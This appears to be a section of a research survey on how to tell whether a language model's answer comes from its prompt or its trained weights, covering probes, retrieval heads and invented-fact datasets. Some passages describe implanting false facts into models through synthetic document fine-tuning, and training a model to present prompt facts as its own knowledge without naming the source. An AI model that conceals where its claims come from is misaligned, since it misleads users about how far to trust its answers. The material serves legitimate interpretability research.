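A model may fail to recall a fact it has learned when the prompt contains a passage. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) selected facts that each model could recall without a passage. They then asked multiple-choice questions about these facts with one to four irrelevant passages in the prompt. The passages were about the same kind of fact, so a question about one person's occupation came with text about other people's occupations.

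Each question offered "unknown" as an option. The table gives the share of questions from PopQA for which the models chose it, under three instructions:

| Model | Combine the passages with your own knowledge | The passages are insufficient, so use your own knowledge | State your own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.4% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
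| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 23.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

These figures don't support the claim in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that models disregard what they learned in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage is relevant. Cheng and colleagues give "more than 60%" for scientific knowledge, and found that models used their own knowledge better with irrelevant passages than with conflicting or complementary ones. The suppression of learned knowledge is still large for every model except o1.

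The right-hand column suggests that the models had not lost the facts. Some may have chosen "unknown" because the passages didn't contain the answer, even though they were instructed to use their own knowledge too. The initial check was also lenient in places. One question asked what cats prey on and offered "fish", "tiger" and "unknown", so a model choosing at random between the two animals would pass half the time.

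Even when a model answers a question correctly many times in a row, it can still get it wrong when the prompt contains other text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Accuracy fell to 33.8% when the prompt contained misleading material, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Misleading material is a harsher test than an irrelevant passage, and the drops in their main experiments were much smaller. For the same model, accuracy fell by 17.6% on facts whose related facts it also knew well, and by 28.8% on facts whose related facts it knew poorly. It may therefore help to ask about related facts as well as repeating the same question.

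For source labels, the gap matters most when a passage contradicts what the model remembers. Suppose a model passes the closed-book test on the capital of Poland, then answers "London" after reading a false passage. A researcher would normally say that the prompt overrode the memory. But if the mere presence of a passage had already stopped the model from recalling "Warsaw", the prompt had no memory to override. The three-prompt test that Brink and colleagues use has the same limitation, because it also leaves out the passage.

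Researchers could repeat the closed-book test with an unrelated passage of similar length and keep only the facts that the model still recalls. The remaining facts would probably be the more famous ones, so the researchers would also have to match their subjects in fame to those in the "prompt" class.

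## Invented facts and facts newer than the training data

Researchers can rule out recall by asking about something the model had no chance to learn, such as the location of the made-up Torre Velmari. This form of labelling by availability also removes any conflict between the prompt and the weights, because the model has no stored location for the tower that a passage in the prompt could contradict.

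To measure how much a conflict with remembered facts affects answers, Basmov and colleagues took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT answered correctly without a text and wrote three one-sentence passages for each. In one example, Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights in the true passage and for immigrants' rights in the false one. The imaginary passage also mentions "women's rights", but it and its question are about "the Zogloxians". All the models scored close to 100% on the true and imaginary passages. On the false ones, GPT-3.5 scored below 70%, as did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts. The models could evidently read sentences this simple, so the conflict probably caused most of the errors. The models declined to answer in 93% of those errors and gave the remembered fact in the other 7%.

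Even without a conflict, a model can take an answer from a passage that doesn't support it. One passage included a sentence saying that the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. When asked what they fought for, ChatGPT answered "women's rights". The label "prompt" is correct because the words came from the passage, but the passage doesn't say that the Zogloxians fought for anything.

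### How researchers check that a fact is absent

Researchers who invent names usually search for them to make sure they don't exist. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 15 fictional news stories of ten events each, with articles and multiple-choice questions about them, and checked the invented names against Wikipedia. GPT-4o might still have retold a real scandal under different names, and a model that had read about the scandal could then have answered from memory. To make this less likely, GPT-4o wrote several incompatible continuations of the story at each step, and the researchers' program picked one at random.

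A name can pass such a search and still suggest an answer, as "Nina Schopenhauer" did. Fictional names are also not always new, so *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates names constructed for the test from things in well-known fiction, which training text probably mentions. In one of their examples, Basmov and colleagues replace "bigos", the name of a Polish stew, with "Zorg", which is also the name of the villain in the film *The Fifth Element*.

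Another check is to ask the questions without the passage and see whether the model does better than chance. A model may beat chance on multiple-choice questions without knowing the facts. When Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes with four options, it scored above 25% even on news it had not seen. They think common sense helped it rule out wrong options. *RepLiQA* (2024), a set of questions about documents that models have not seen, makes guessing harder. Its question writers had instructions to include details unique to the document and to base the answers on it rather than on outside knowledge.

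Calderon and colleagues found that models can fail to recall facts they have stored, so chance performance doesn't prove that a fact is absent from the weights. This matters little for an invented fact, because there is other evidence that it is absent, but it matters for a real, obscure one.

For news, researchers rely mainly on the cut-off, the date when a model's training data ends. The reported cut-off for GPT-4 Turbo was December 2023, but its accuracy on the quizzes dropped sharply around March 2023. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the data from some sources ended earlier than the reported date. An earlier cut-off wouldn't affect "prompt" labels for news from 2024, which would be absent from the training data either way, but it would make "memory" labels unreliable for news from autumn 2023, which the model may never have learned.

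Something newer than the training data can still have a name that appears in it. A new song, for example, can have the same title as an old one. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used 283 songs released after their models' cut-off as examples of unknown names, but acknowledged that the training data might contain some of the titles.

All of these checks become unreliable over time, because a later model may train on the news they use, or on the invented articles once those are online. Glockner and colleagues released NeoQA in encrypted form to make this less likely.

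### Heads that copy a planted sentence

The best-known source signal to come from this design is the activity of retrieval heads, attention heads that copy requested text from the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found them by planting a sentence, called the needle, in a long unrelated document and asking about it. In one needle, the ideal way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. The researchers checked the models' outputs by hand to make sure the models could not answer from memory. The Dolores Park needle has since appeared in published papers, so a newer model may well have learned it.

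A head counts as copying a token if two things are true while the model writes that token. The position to which the head attends most must lie in the needle, and it must contain the same token. If *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g* is the set that the head copies, then

retrieval score = |*g* ∩ *k*| / |*k*|

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle placed at different depths. They set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1.

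The researchers report that less than 5% of heads are retrieval heads, although their detailed results give 3% to 6% at this threshold. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored zero. When the researchers disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, the score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100 in every model. Disabling random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still gave a plausible answer about San Francisco, but it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich.

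Disabling the heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles, by up to 23.1%. It made little difference on exam-style questions that the model answered directly, presumably from memory. This would be expected if the heads retrieve information from the prompt, but the two sets of questions also differ in form and difficulty, which could also explain the result.

When the model reasoned step by step, disabling the copying heads hurt its performance on the exam-style questions too. Wu and colleagues explain that step-by-step reasoning requires the model to look back at the question and at its own earlier text. This could mislead a source detector, because if a model recalls "Paris" while reasoning and then copies it into its final answer, copying heads may be active even though the fact came from the weights.

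Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, object that the original score rewards only exact copying, so it can miss heads that find text the model then paraphrases. Their score measures attention from the question to the relevant document. For a question *q* with |*q*| tokens, it is

query-focused score = (1/|*q*|) × total attention from the tokens of *q* to the tokens of the relevant document

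In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also in the top 32 by the original score. Disabling the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while disabling the original set had a much smaller effect. However, the new score has a drawback for source detection because it uses only the question's attention, not the attention when the model answers, and a model can find the right passage and still answer from memory.

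In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to exact copying but scored the heads separately for each token of the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. They compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that copy most on average. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.35. It fell to 0.12 when they extended the list to 100 heads.

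The fixed list of 100 heads contains nearly all of the 13 active ones, although Lin and colleagues conclude that even a longer list leaves most of them out. With sets of these sizes, the similarity cannot exceed 0.13 even if the list contains every active head, and the reported value is 0.12. A detector that monitors 100 heads should therefore miss few active heads in this model, while one that monitors 20 would miss roughly a third.

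Disabling the heads active at each token did more damage than disabling an equal number from the fixed list. Part of that difference is expected, because the researchers chose the active heads using the same token they then tested the model on.

The list of heads also depends on the scoring method and on training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.54 between two ways of scoring the heads of an OLMo model. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) found that further training raised the share of retrieval heads in one model from 4.2% to 7.3%. A detector built on these heads would need a new list for each model, and possibly for each version of it.

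### The same article with invented names

Invented passages may simply be harder to read than real ones. Measuring this requires real and invented questions that are otherwise alike. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, point out that earlier comparisons, including those based on RepLiQA and a benchmark named CofCA, used different questions for the two conditions. Any gap could have come from the questions. They built matched pairs instead:

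1. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known topics, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota.
2. They wrote 12 questions for each article, covering every combination of four kinds of question and three kinds of answer. The questions ask for a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, or another inference. The answer either changes with the names and numbers, stays the same, or is missing from the document.
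3. They marked the names, numbers and dates and wrote rules for replacing them. If 14 casualties consist of 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in order, and values stay close enough to the originals that nobody lives to 800.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed new names, which the researchers checked against Wikipedia and the web. A solver chose numbers that satisfied the rules.
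5. They made ten invented versions of each article, which gave 12,000 invented questions to compare with the 1,200 real ones.

Claude also drafted the questions and rules. Fifteen people then reviewed the drafts, and almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed changes. The reviewers also looked for descriptions that would identify the real subject under any name, such as "the greatest sprinter", and made them vaguer where they could.

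The models had to answer from the document alone. The table's middle columns give the change in percentage points on questions whose answers changed. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that matched the real-world fact on invented reasoning questions.

| Model | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, invented | Change, reasoning | Change, extraction | Reverted to the real fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
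| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | −7.8 | −3.1 | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | −8.0 | −7.8 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | −6.6 | −5.0 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | −7.0 | −7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 89.08% | 86.34% | −6.5 | −5.4 | 2.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | −6.5 | −4.2 | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | −6.6 | −1.9 | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | −8.1 | −9.3 | 1.0% |
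| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | −7.8 | −6.0 | 2.5% |

Reasoning accuracy fell for all nine models, by more than chance would explain. The largest drop on any question type was 15.7 points, for OLMo 3 7B Instruct on inference questions. One invented article dates the liberation of "Velanthor" to 1938 and the formation of the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" to 1949. When asked how many years separated the two events, OLMo answered 9 instead of 11.

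Extraction accuracy also fell for every model, and the drop was statistically significant for six of them. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell as much on extraction as on reasoning, and OLMo 3 7B Think's fell more on extraction. Extraction only requires finding a stated answer, so these models seem to have had trouble with the invented text before any reasoning began. Claude's accuracy fell much more on reasoning than on extraction.

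When the correct answer was the same in both versions, the results were less consistent. Changes in reasoning accuracy ranged from −6.0 to +1.5 points, and only three models had a significant drop. These documents were just as full of invented names, so part of the difficulty may come from working with an unfamiliar answer. But the questions were also different and may have been easier in other ways.

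The low figures in the last column are not very surprising, because a question about Velanthor is unlikely to make the model recall the real country. Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on four models, keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. Even then, only 2.0% to 3.2% of wrong reasoning answers matched the real fact. This supports the "prompt" label for MemoReason's invented versions, since memory of the original articles rarely shows up in the answers. It also means that a wrong answer shouldn't be labeled "memory" just because it doesn't match the passage.

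The researchers could not fully explain the drops. They counted how often the replaced names appeared in OLMo 3 7B Think's training data and found no clear relationship with the loss of accuracy. On questions whose answers stayed the same, OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost 3.8 points when only the names changed, and Qwen3.5 35B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed. Unfamiliar names therefore probably don't fully explain the drops.

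The difficulty of the text is a confound. If all the "prompt" answers come from invented passages and all the "memory" answers from questions about real subjects, a probe could separate them by detecting signs of difficulty, such as low confidence. Keeping only correct answers would help, but a model can answer correctly with low confidence. Researchers could also group answers by confidence and score the probe separately on each group.

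### A probe that recognises names

Familiarity is a more serious confound, because models have a strong internal signal for it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this signal in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once. For each feature, they calculated

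separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

Some features responded almost exclusively to known names, and others almost exclusively to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features also distinguished real film and song titles from altered ones.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question in a test on unknown names. It also weakened the attention of heads that normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to make up facts about an invented player, Wilson Brown. Familiarity is therefore part of how the model recalls facts, so a signal of familiarity is hard to separate from a signal that an answer came from memory.

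A probe can detect almost perfectly whether a name is familiar to a model, even when the prompt contains no passage. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models questions such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" The test had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories. Probes on the last token of the prompt distinguished famous from invented names with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 to 1.00, where guessing would give 0.5. None of the answers could have come from a passage, so the probes could not have learned to tell whether a model was using its prompt or its weights. By detecting familiarity, a similar probe could still score almost perfectly on a test that paired invented passages with closed-book questions about celebrities.

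Using obscure real people instead of invented ones wouldn't solve the problem. Among athletes, the probes separated famous from obscure names just as well.

Rare tokens add to the difference. Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, often break an unusual name into more fragments than a common one. In Brzezinka's test, the number of tokens alone distinguished famous from invented athletes with an area under the curve of 0.61 to 0.68. The probes could also tell obscure athletes from invented ones, at 0.82 to 0.91, although the models presumably knew almost nothing about either. Either the invented names were unusual in some way beyond being unknown, or the models were slightly familiar with the obscure ones.

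Brzezinka (2026) ran a larger test in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, choosing invented names so that token count gave almost no clue to which names were real. The probes still separated real from invented names in all four model families. In models adapted to Polish, the probes' scores also rose with Wikipedia page views, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. For the other models the correlation was at most 0.11. Sorting names into "known" and "unknown" may therefore leave differences in familiarity within each group, and the size of those differences depends on the model.

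An unknown name can also trigger copying. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a model received the question "Capital of Norlandia?" In one late layer, the logit lens gave "Nor", the start of the invented name, a probability of about 99%. For questions about real places, it favoured "The". A detector that relies on signs of copying could therefore respond to invented names even when the prompt has no passage to copy an answer from.

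Tests that use invented facts give the model no competing memory by design. If a false passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model may still recall "Paris" even if it answers "Rome", but it has no remembered answer to suppress for the invented Torre Velmari. A detector trained only on invented towers could therefore learn to output "prompt" whenever it finds no trace of a remembered answer. It would then fail on a true passage about the Eiffel Tower, where the model might both read "Paris" in the passage and recall it.

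For fame, the remedy was to include equal numbers of all four combinations of fame and source. Here one of the combinations is missing:

| Source label | Name the model knows | Name the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | New or invented fact about a real person | Invented fact about an invented person |
| Memory | Closed-book question about a famous person | None: the model has no fact to recall |

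News from after the cut-off can fill the top left cell, because it often concerns people who appear in the training data. Researchers would have to choose facts with no earlier version, such as what a minister ate at last week's summit. If the news is that a company has a new chief executive, the model's weights may still hold the old one's name, which would compete with the name in the prompt. The bottom right cell stays empty unless researchers train the model further on documents about invented subjects, such as those in the FictionalQA dataset.

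## Facts trained into the weights on purpose

Researchers can use training to create examples in which they know the source of the answer. They write documents that place the Torre Velmari in Rome, train one copy of a model on them, and ask that copy where the tower is without giving the location in the prompt. They ask a second copy, which has not learned the location, the same question with the location in its prompt. If both copies answer "Rome", the first copy's answer came from its weights and the second's from its prompt, unless either copy made a lucky guess.

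Training and prompting can each be present or absent, which gives four cells:

| | Location not in the prompt | Location in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Copy not trained on the location | Neither source has it, so correct answers measure guessing | Only the prompt has it, so correct answers get the label "prompt" |
| Copy trained on the location | Only the weights have it, so correct answers get the label "memory", though a few may be guesses | Both sources have it, so availability gives no label, but researchers can check what a detector outputs |

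The subject, question and answer are the same in the two labelled cells, so a probe can't tell the cells apart by topic or by how plausible "Rome" is. It could still tell them apart by whether the prompt contains a passage, so researchers can add an unrelated passage to the prompt that lacks one and then check that the trained copy still recalls the fact.

The two copies are harder to match on familiarity with the name "Torre Velmari", because only the first was trained on hundreds of documents about the tower. One remedy is to train both copies on documents about the tower's height, architect and history, but include its location in only one copy's documents.

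### A hundred fictional events

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built a collection of documents and questions for this kind of training. GPT-4o did the writing:

1. It wrote 100 short premises for fictional events, each based on a given year and some random words. Its instructions ruled out science-fiction themes such as time travel.
2. It expanded each premise into a fact sheet listing people, places, times and causes.
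3. It turned each sheet into 15 documents, which were news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts.
4. It wrote five questions about each document, 7,500 in all. One asks where the first pilot test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" took place (at Lake Ypsilon).
5. It tried to answer every question twice, with the document and without it. The researchers used only questions that it failed without the document, and removed exact duplicates. That left 3,036.

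The researchers then trained Llama and Gemma models on batches with 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text. Before this training, the models could complete almost none of the documents word for word, which suggests that the text was new to them. In one experiment, the researchers trained on two thirds of the events and held out the rest. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions with four options:

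| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% |
| Events held out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on the events in the training documents and by 12.9 points on held-out events, which suggests that almost none of the gain came from memory of the fictional facts. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the original would attribute all 13.4 points to memory. The guessing cell in the two-by-two design therefore needs a model given the same kind of training on other facts.

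Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learned general patterns in the fictional documents. The multiple-choice format probably helped it answer correctly, because a program had picked the wrong options from the answers to other questions. For the question of who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, the options were "Thomas Bright", "tie", "Western and Eastern" and a phrase about acoustic engineering. Only one of these is a person's name, so the model could choose it without having learned the fact, and open-ended questions would be a stricter test.

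Training on the fact sheets instead of the documents improved accuracy least, although the model had memorised most of the sheets. This may be partly because there were far fewer sheets than documents, so the model went through each sheet more often. Either way, a model can store a text almost word for word and still fail to answer questions about it.

Random facts make guessing much easier to rule out. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) used biographies of 100,000 invented people and drew nearly every detail independently of the others. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so learning the general style of the biographies would hardly help a model guess one. Each biography had six sentences, each following one of about 50 patterns. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) used a similar method, with 25 patterns for each kind of detail. It found that shuffling the order of the details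 was critical for teaching a model knowledge it could use flexibly, and that some variety in wording was also needed.

### Small models trained from scratch

Llama 3.1 8B had already learned from a huge amount of text before it saw any fictional events, but researchers who train a small transformer from scratch control all of its training data. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) did this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

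Each training sequence showed eight characters, each followed by its number label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had appeared three times among the first eight. The model could then copy the label from the sequence or learn it over many sequences.

Two tests each removed one of these sources:

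- **Context only.** The sequence contained two characters that were not in the training data, with four examples of each. The researchers assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random for every sequence, so the weights could not help. Guessing would score one half.
- **Weights only.** The ninth character came from the training data and kept its old label, but it did not appear among the first eight. Guessing would usually score 1 in 1,600.

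Models that saw more bursty sequences in training did better on the context test and worse on the weights test. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Some models that relied on context early in training relied more on their weights later. When all characters were equally common, no model did well on both tests.

Chan and colleagues then made some characters much more common than others. If *x* is a character's rank, with 1 for the most common, its probability was

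*p*(*x*) ∝ 1/*x*^α

With α = 1, close to the distribution of words in natural languages, a model did well on both tests. But it had learned labels only for common characters. The researchers measured this on the ten most frequent characters, and accuracy on the rest stayed at chance for every α they tried.

A character's fame can be a confound even when researchers control all the training data. In the model that did well on both tests, every reliable "memory" answer would be about a common character. But the researchers know exactly how common each character was, so they can choose "prompt" examples about equally common characters.

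In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, a different group (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explained the trade-off with a simplified model in which a gate chooses between a predictor that uses the context and one that uses the weights. The model predicted when learning from context would appear and later fade, and real transformers trained on the same simplified data behaved similarly. This similarity is only weak evidence that language models contain such a gate, but if they did, its setting would be an ideal way to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or the weights.

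### The same false fact, prompted and trained

Researchers can also train a model on false facts about real subjects, so that it answers from its weights that, for example, the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. In most tests with false passages, answers from the prompt are false and answers from the weights are true. After this training, the same false answer can come from either source.

Researchers usually train a false fact into a model's weights by synthetic document fine-tuning. One language model writes many documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and researchers train another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested which features of the documents matter by having Claude revise poor ones. Stating the fact clearly and keeping every document consistent with the same background story helped a lot. Realism and the apparent credibility of the people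 and institutions mentioned mattered much less.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for signs inside Qwen3-8B that it registers a statement as false. They used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer *l*, they fitted a matrix *J* that converts the layer's vector *h* into the form used by the final layer, then applied the model's last step, *U*, as the logit lens does:

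scores = *U*(*J*ₗ*h*ₗ)

They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese, and averaged the count over layers 16 to 28. These readings come from the point just after the fact in the prompt, before the user's question:

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
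| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on a different false fact | False | 0.324 |
| Trained on this false fact | False | 0.006 |

The second row is the cell where only the prompt contains the fact, and the last row is the cell where both the prompt and the weights contain it. The statement is false in both, but only the original model represents it as false. A source probe trained on false facts could therefore detect whether the model represents a statement as false, instead of where the answer came from, even if the wording and truth of the facts match perfectly. Plausible facts about invented subjects are less prone to this problem.

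Fine-tuning might have changed the model's vectors so much that the lens no longer worked, so Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model. The readings for true and false facts still differed by at most 0.004. The third row is another control. Training on a different false fact accounts for about two fifths of the drop from 0.534 to 0.006, so part of the effect does not depend on the particular fact.

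When the original model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as its source, but training can remove this acknowledgment. Sutradhar and Roger trained models on documents about many different facts, with the relevant fact in a prompt before each document, so that the models would treat any fact in that position as their own knowledge. After training on 4,000 facts, Qwen3-8B used new facts from the prompt in about 76% of its answers to simple questions without mentioning the prompt, even though those facts appeared only there.

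Models trained this way more often named the prompt as a fact's source when the fact concerned an event after their training cut-off. Sutradhar and Roger attribute this to the models' lack of earlier knowledge about the event. A model's answer about a fact's source may therefore depend partly on its other knowledge of the subject.

### A document converted into weights

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, describe a system in which a document supplied by a user becomes part of the weights. A separate network processes the document once and outputs an adapter, a small set of additional weights for Qwen3-4B. Where the model would normally multiply an input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, it now computes

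*Wx* + (α/*r*)*BAx*

The adapter supplies the two thin matrices *A* and *B*, while α and *r* are fixed numbers. The model then receives the question without the document. It needs no training on the document, and removing the adapter restores the original model.

To check that answers came from the document, the researchers wrote pairs of passages that were identical except for one made-up detail, such as a name or date. They converted each passage into its own adapter and asked the same question with each. They also tested passages about fictional subjects and passages that contradicted well-known facts.

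| Test | No document | Document in the prompt | Document as an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired passages: correct value | 0.4% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
| Paired passages: both of a pair correct | 0.0% | 88.6% | 56.3% |
| Paired passages: value from the other passage | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Fictional subjects: correct | 1.3% | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| Contradictions: document's answer | 0.0% | 84.7% | 56.1% |
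| Contradictions: remembered answer | 100.0% | 11.9% | 32.4% |

The two passages in each pair have the same subject, style and difficulty, so if the answer changes with the adapter, the made-up value must be the reason.

By the definitions used so far, all the answers in the last column come from the weights, because the prompt contains only the question. But the facts came from a document that someone supplied for the task. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot stored the airline's fare policy in an adapter. A detector that looks for attention heads copying from the prompt would output "memory", which would be correct about where the information was stored but would mislead a customer who wanted to know whether the answer came from the airline's policy.

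"Prompt or weights" combines two properties: where the information is when the model answers, and whether it came from the original training or from a document supplied later. Adapters separate these properties, so a source label for a model that uses adapters has to give both. Researchers can establish whether the supplied document mattered by swapping adapters. When Zhong and colleagues replaced each adapter with one made from another document, the model's score on a set of reading questions fell from 46.3 to 7.2.

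Documents that contradict what the model remembers can also be used to test detectors. When such a document is trained into an adapter, its answer and the remembered one both come from weights, so the two conflict even though neither is in the prompt. A detector that outputs "prompt" for these answers is probably responding to the conflict.

### Are implanted facts like ordinary memories?

The main objection to this design is that a model learns about the Eiffel Tower from many different texts during its original training, but learns about the Torre Velmari in one short run at the end. If it stores the two facts differently, a detector developed on implanted facts may fail on ordinary ones.

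There is some evidence against this. According to Sutradhar and Roger, *Believe It or Not* found that synthetic documents, unlike prompts, gave models facts that they applied to related questions, maintained when challenged and represented much like genuine knowledge. The similar falsity readings, 0.006 for an implanted fact and 0.007 for a true one, are further evidence. But two facts can both lack signs of falsity and still be stored in different places. Zhong and colleagues' adapters change only the feed-forward layers, so finding the implanted facts there would not show where models store ordinary facts.

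The form of the training documents seems to matter. *How do language models learn facts?* cites earlier findings that large language models have information about a person available as soon as the name appears. Models trained on invented biographies also had it available at that point when the order of the details varied and some people had several biographies. Causal tracing could test this similarity more directly. If implanted facts work like the ones Meng and colleagues traced, they should produce the same peak in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token.

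Researchers could also test a finished detector on facts from a model's original training. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of OLMo 2 and wrote questions about what they found, including subjects that appeared only once. They compared these with questions about events after the model's release. The largest model answered 80% to 83% of the first group correctly and about 44% of the second. Part of this gap comes from how the questions were selected, because the second group contained only questions that three OLMo models had always failed in an open-ended version. The groups also differ in date and topic, since the researchers could check what the model had trained on but not choose it.

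Training on invented subjects can also change how a model treats names it has never encountered. Sutradhar and Roger asked whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words:

*p* = *P*(real) / (*P*(real) + *P*(fictional))

The researchers used 24 invented things, such as the mineral "orrenite", and matched each with a real one, such as olivine. In the original model, the average *p* was 0.938 higher for the real things than for the invented ones. In models each trained on documents about one false fact, it was 0.620 higher. Nearly all of the change came from the invented things, whose average *p* rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while the average for the real ones stayed at about 0.95.

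If all the "memory" answers come from a trained copy and all the "prompt" answers from an untouched one, a probe could separate them by how real an unfamiliar name seems, or by any other trace that training leaves. Researchers could instead train both copies on documents about invented towers, teaching the first copy the locations of half the towers and the second copy the locations of the other half. They could then put each missing location in the prompt. Both copies would be trained and would produce both kinds of answer, so a probe could not score well just by identifying which copy it was reading.

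## Labels made without contradicting the model

Training two copies of a model on invented towers gives closely matched examples, but it takes work, and the facts are artificial. Brink and colleagues take their questions from ordinary Wikipedia text and do not change the model's weights. Their dataset, AttriWiki, uses labelling by availability. They add no false statements, so they don't deliberately give the model a conflict to resolve.

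### From a Wikipedia passage to a labelled answer

One passage that the researchers use as an example is about the Battle of Evesham in 1265, where the future Edward I led the forces of his father, King Henry III. A name like "King Henry III" goes through six steps:

1. The researchers sample 20,000 Wikipedia pages and discard excerpts shorter than 300 characters.
2. Software lists the names in each excerpt and drops those that resemble the page title or each other. GPT-4o mini picks up to three of the rest, mixing well-known and lesser-known names.
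3. The model being tested tries to produce the name in three formats. One is a dialogue in which Alice describes the king but can't remember his name, and Bob is about to supply it. Another is a plain question. The last is the passage itself, cut off just before it first mentions the name.
4. If any format produces the name, it counts as known, and GPT-4o mini removes every mention of it from the passage. If all three fail, the name counts as unknown and stays in the passage, and GPT-4o mini removes a different name.
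5. GPT-4o mini adds a sentence that stops just before the name, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named".
6. The model completes the sentence. The researchers record its activations in every layer at two positions, the first generated token and the last token of the name.

Known names give "memory" examples and unknown names give "prompt" examples. Each of the three models has between 24,336 and 27,244 examples. Llama 3.1 8B has about five "memory" examples for every three "prompt" examples, while Qwen2.5 7B has about equal numbers of each.

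Because GPT-4o mini removes a name from the passages in both classes, a probe can't distinguish the classes just by detecting edits. The instructions also forbid filler words such as "someone" and "elsewhere", which could reveal where a name used to be.

The model needs to pass only one of the three tests because Brink and colleagues would rather include a question that the model can't answer than one with two possible sources. The format with the shortened passage also checks whether the model can recall the name when related text is present, which an ordinary closed-book test doesn't. But that text may contain hints, and so may the final passage. In an example that removes "United Kingdom" from a passage about Winston Churchill, the edited version no longer mentions "British" or "England" but keeps Churchill, the Second World War and Oxfordshire. A model that then answers "United Kingdom"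 gets the name from its weights, but the passage helps it a lot.

"Unknown" here means that the model could not produce the name from these descriptions, even if the name itself is famous. A model may answer many questions about France correctly but fail to produce "France" as the answer to a question about an obscure sculptor, so "France" could be a "prompt" answer for one passage and a "memory" answer for another.

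### Three classifiers

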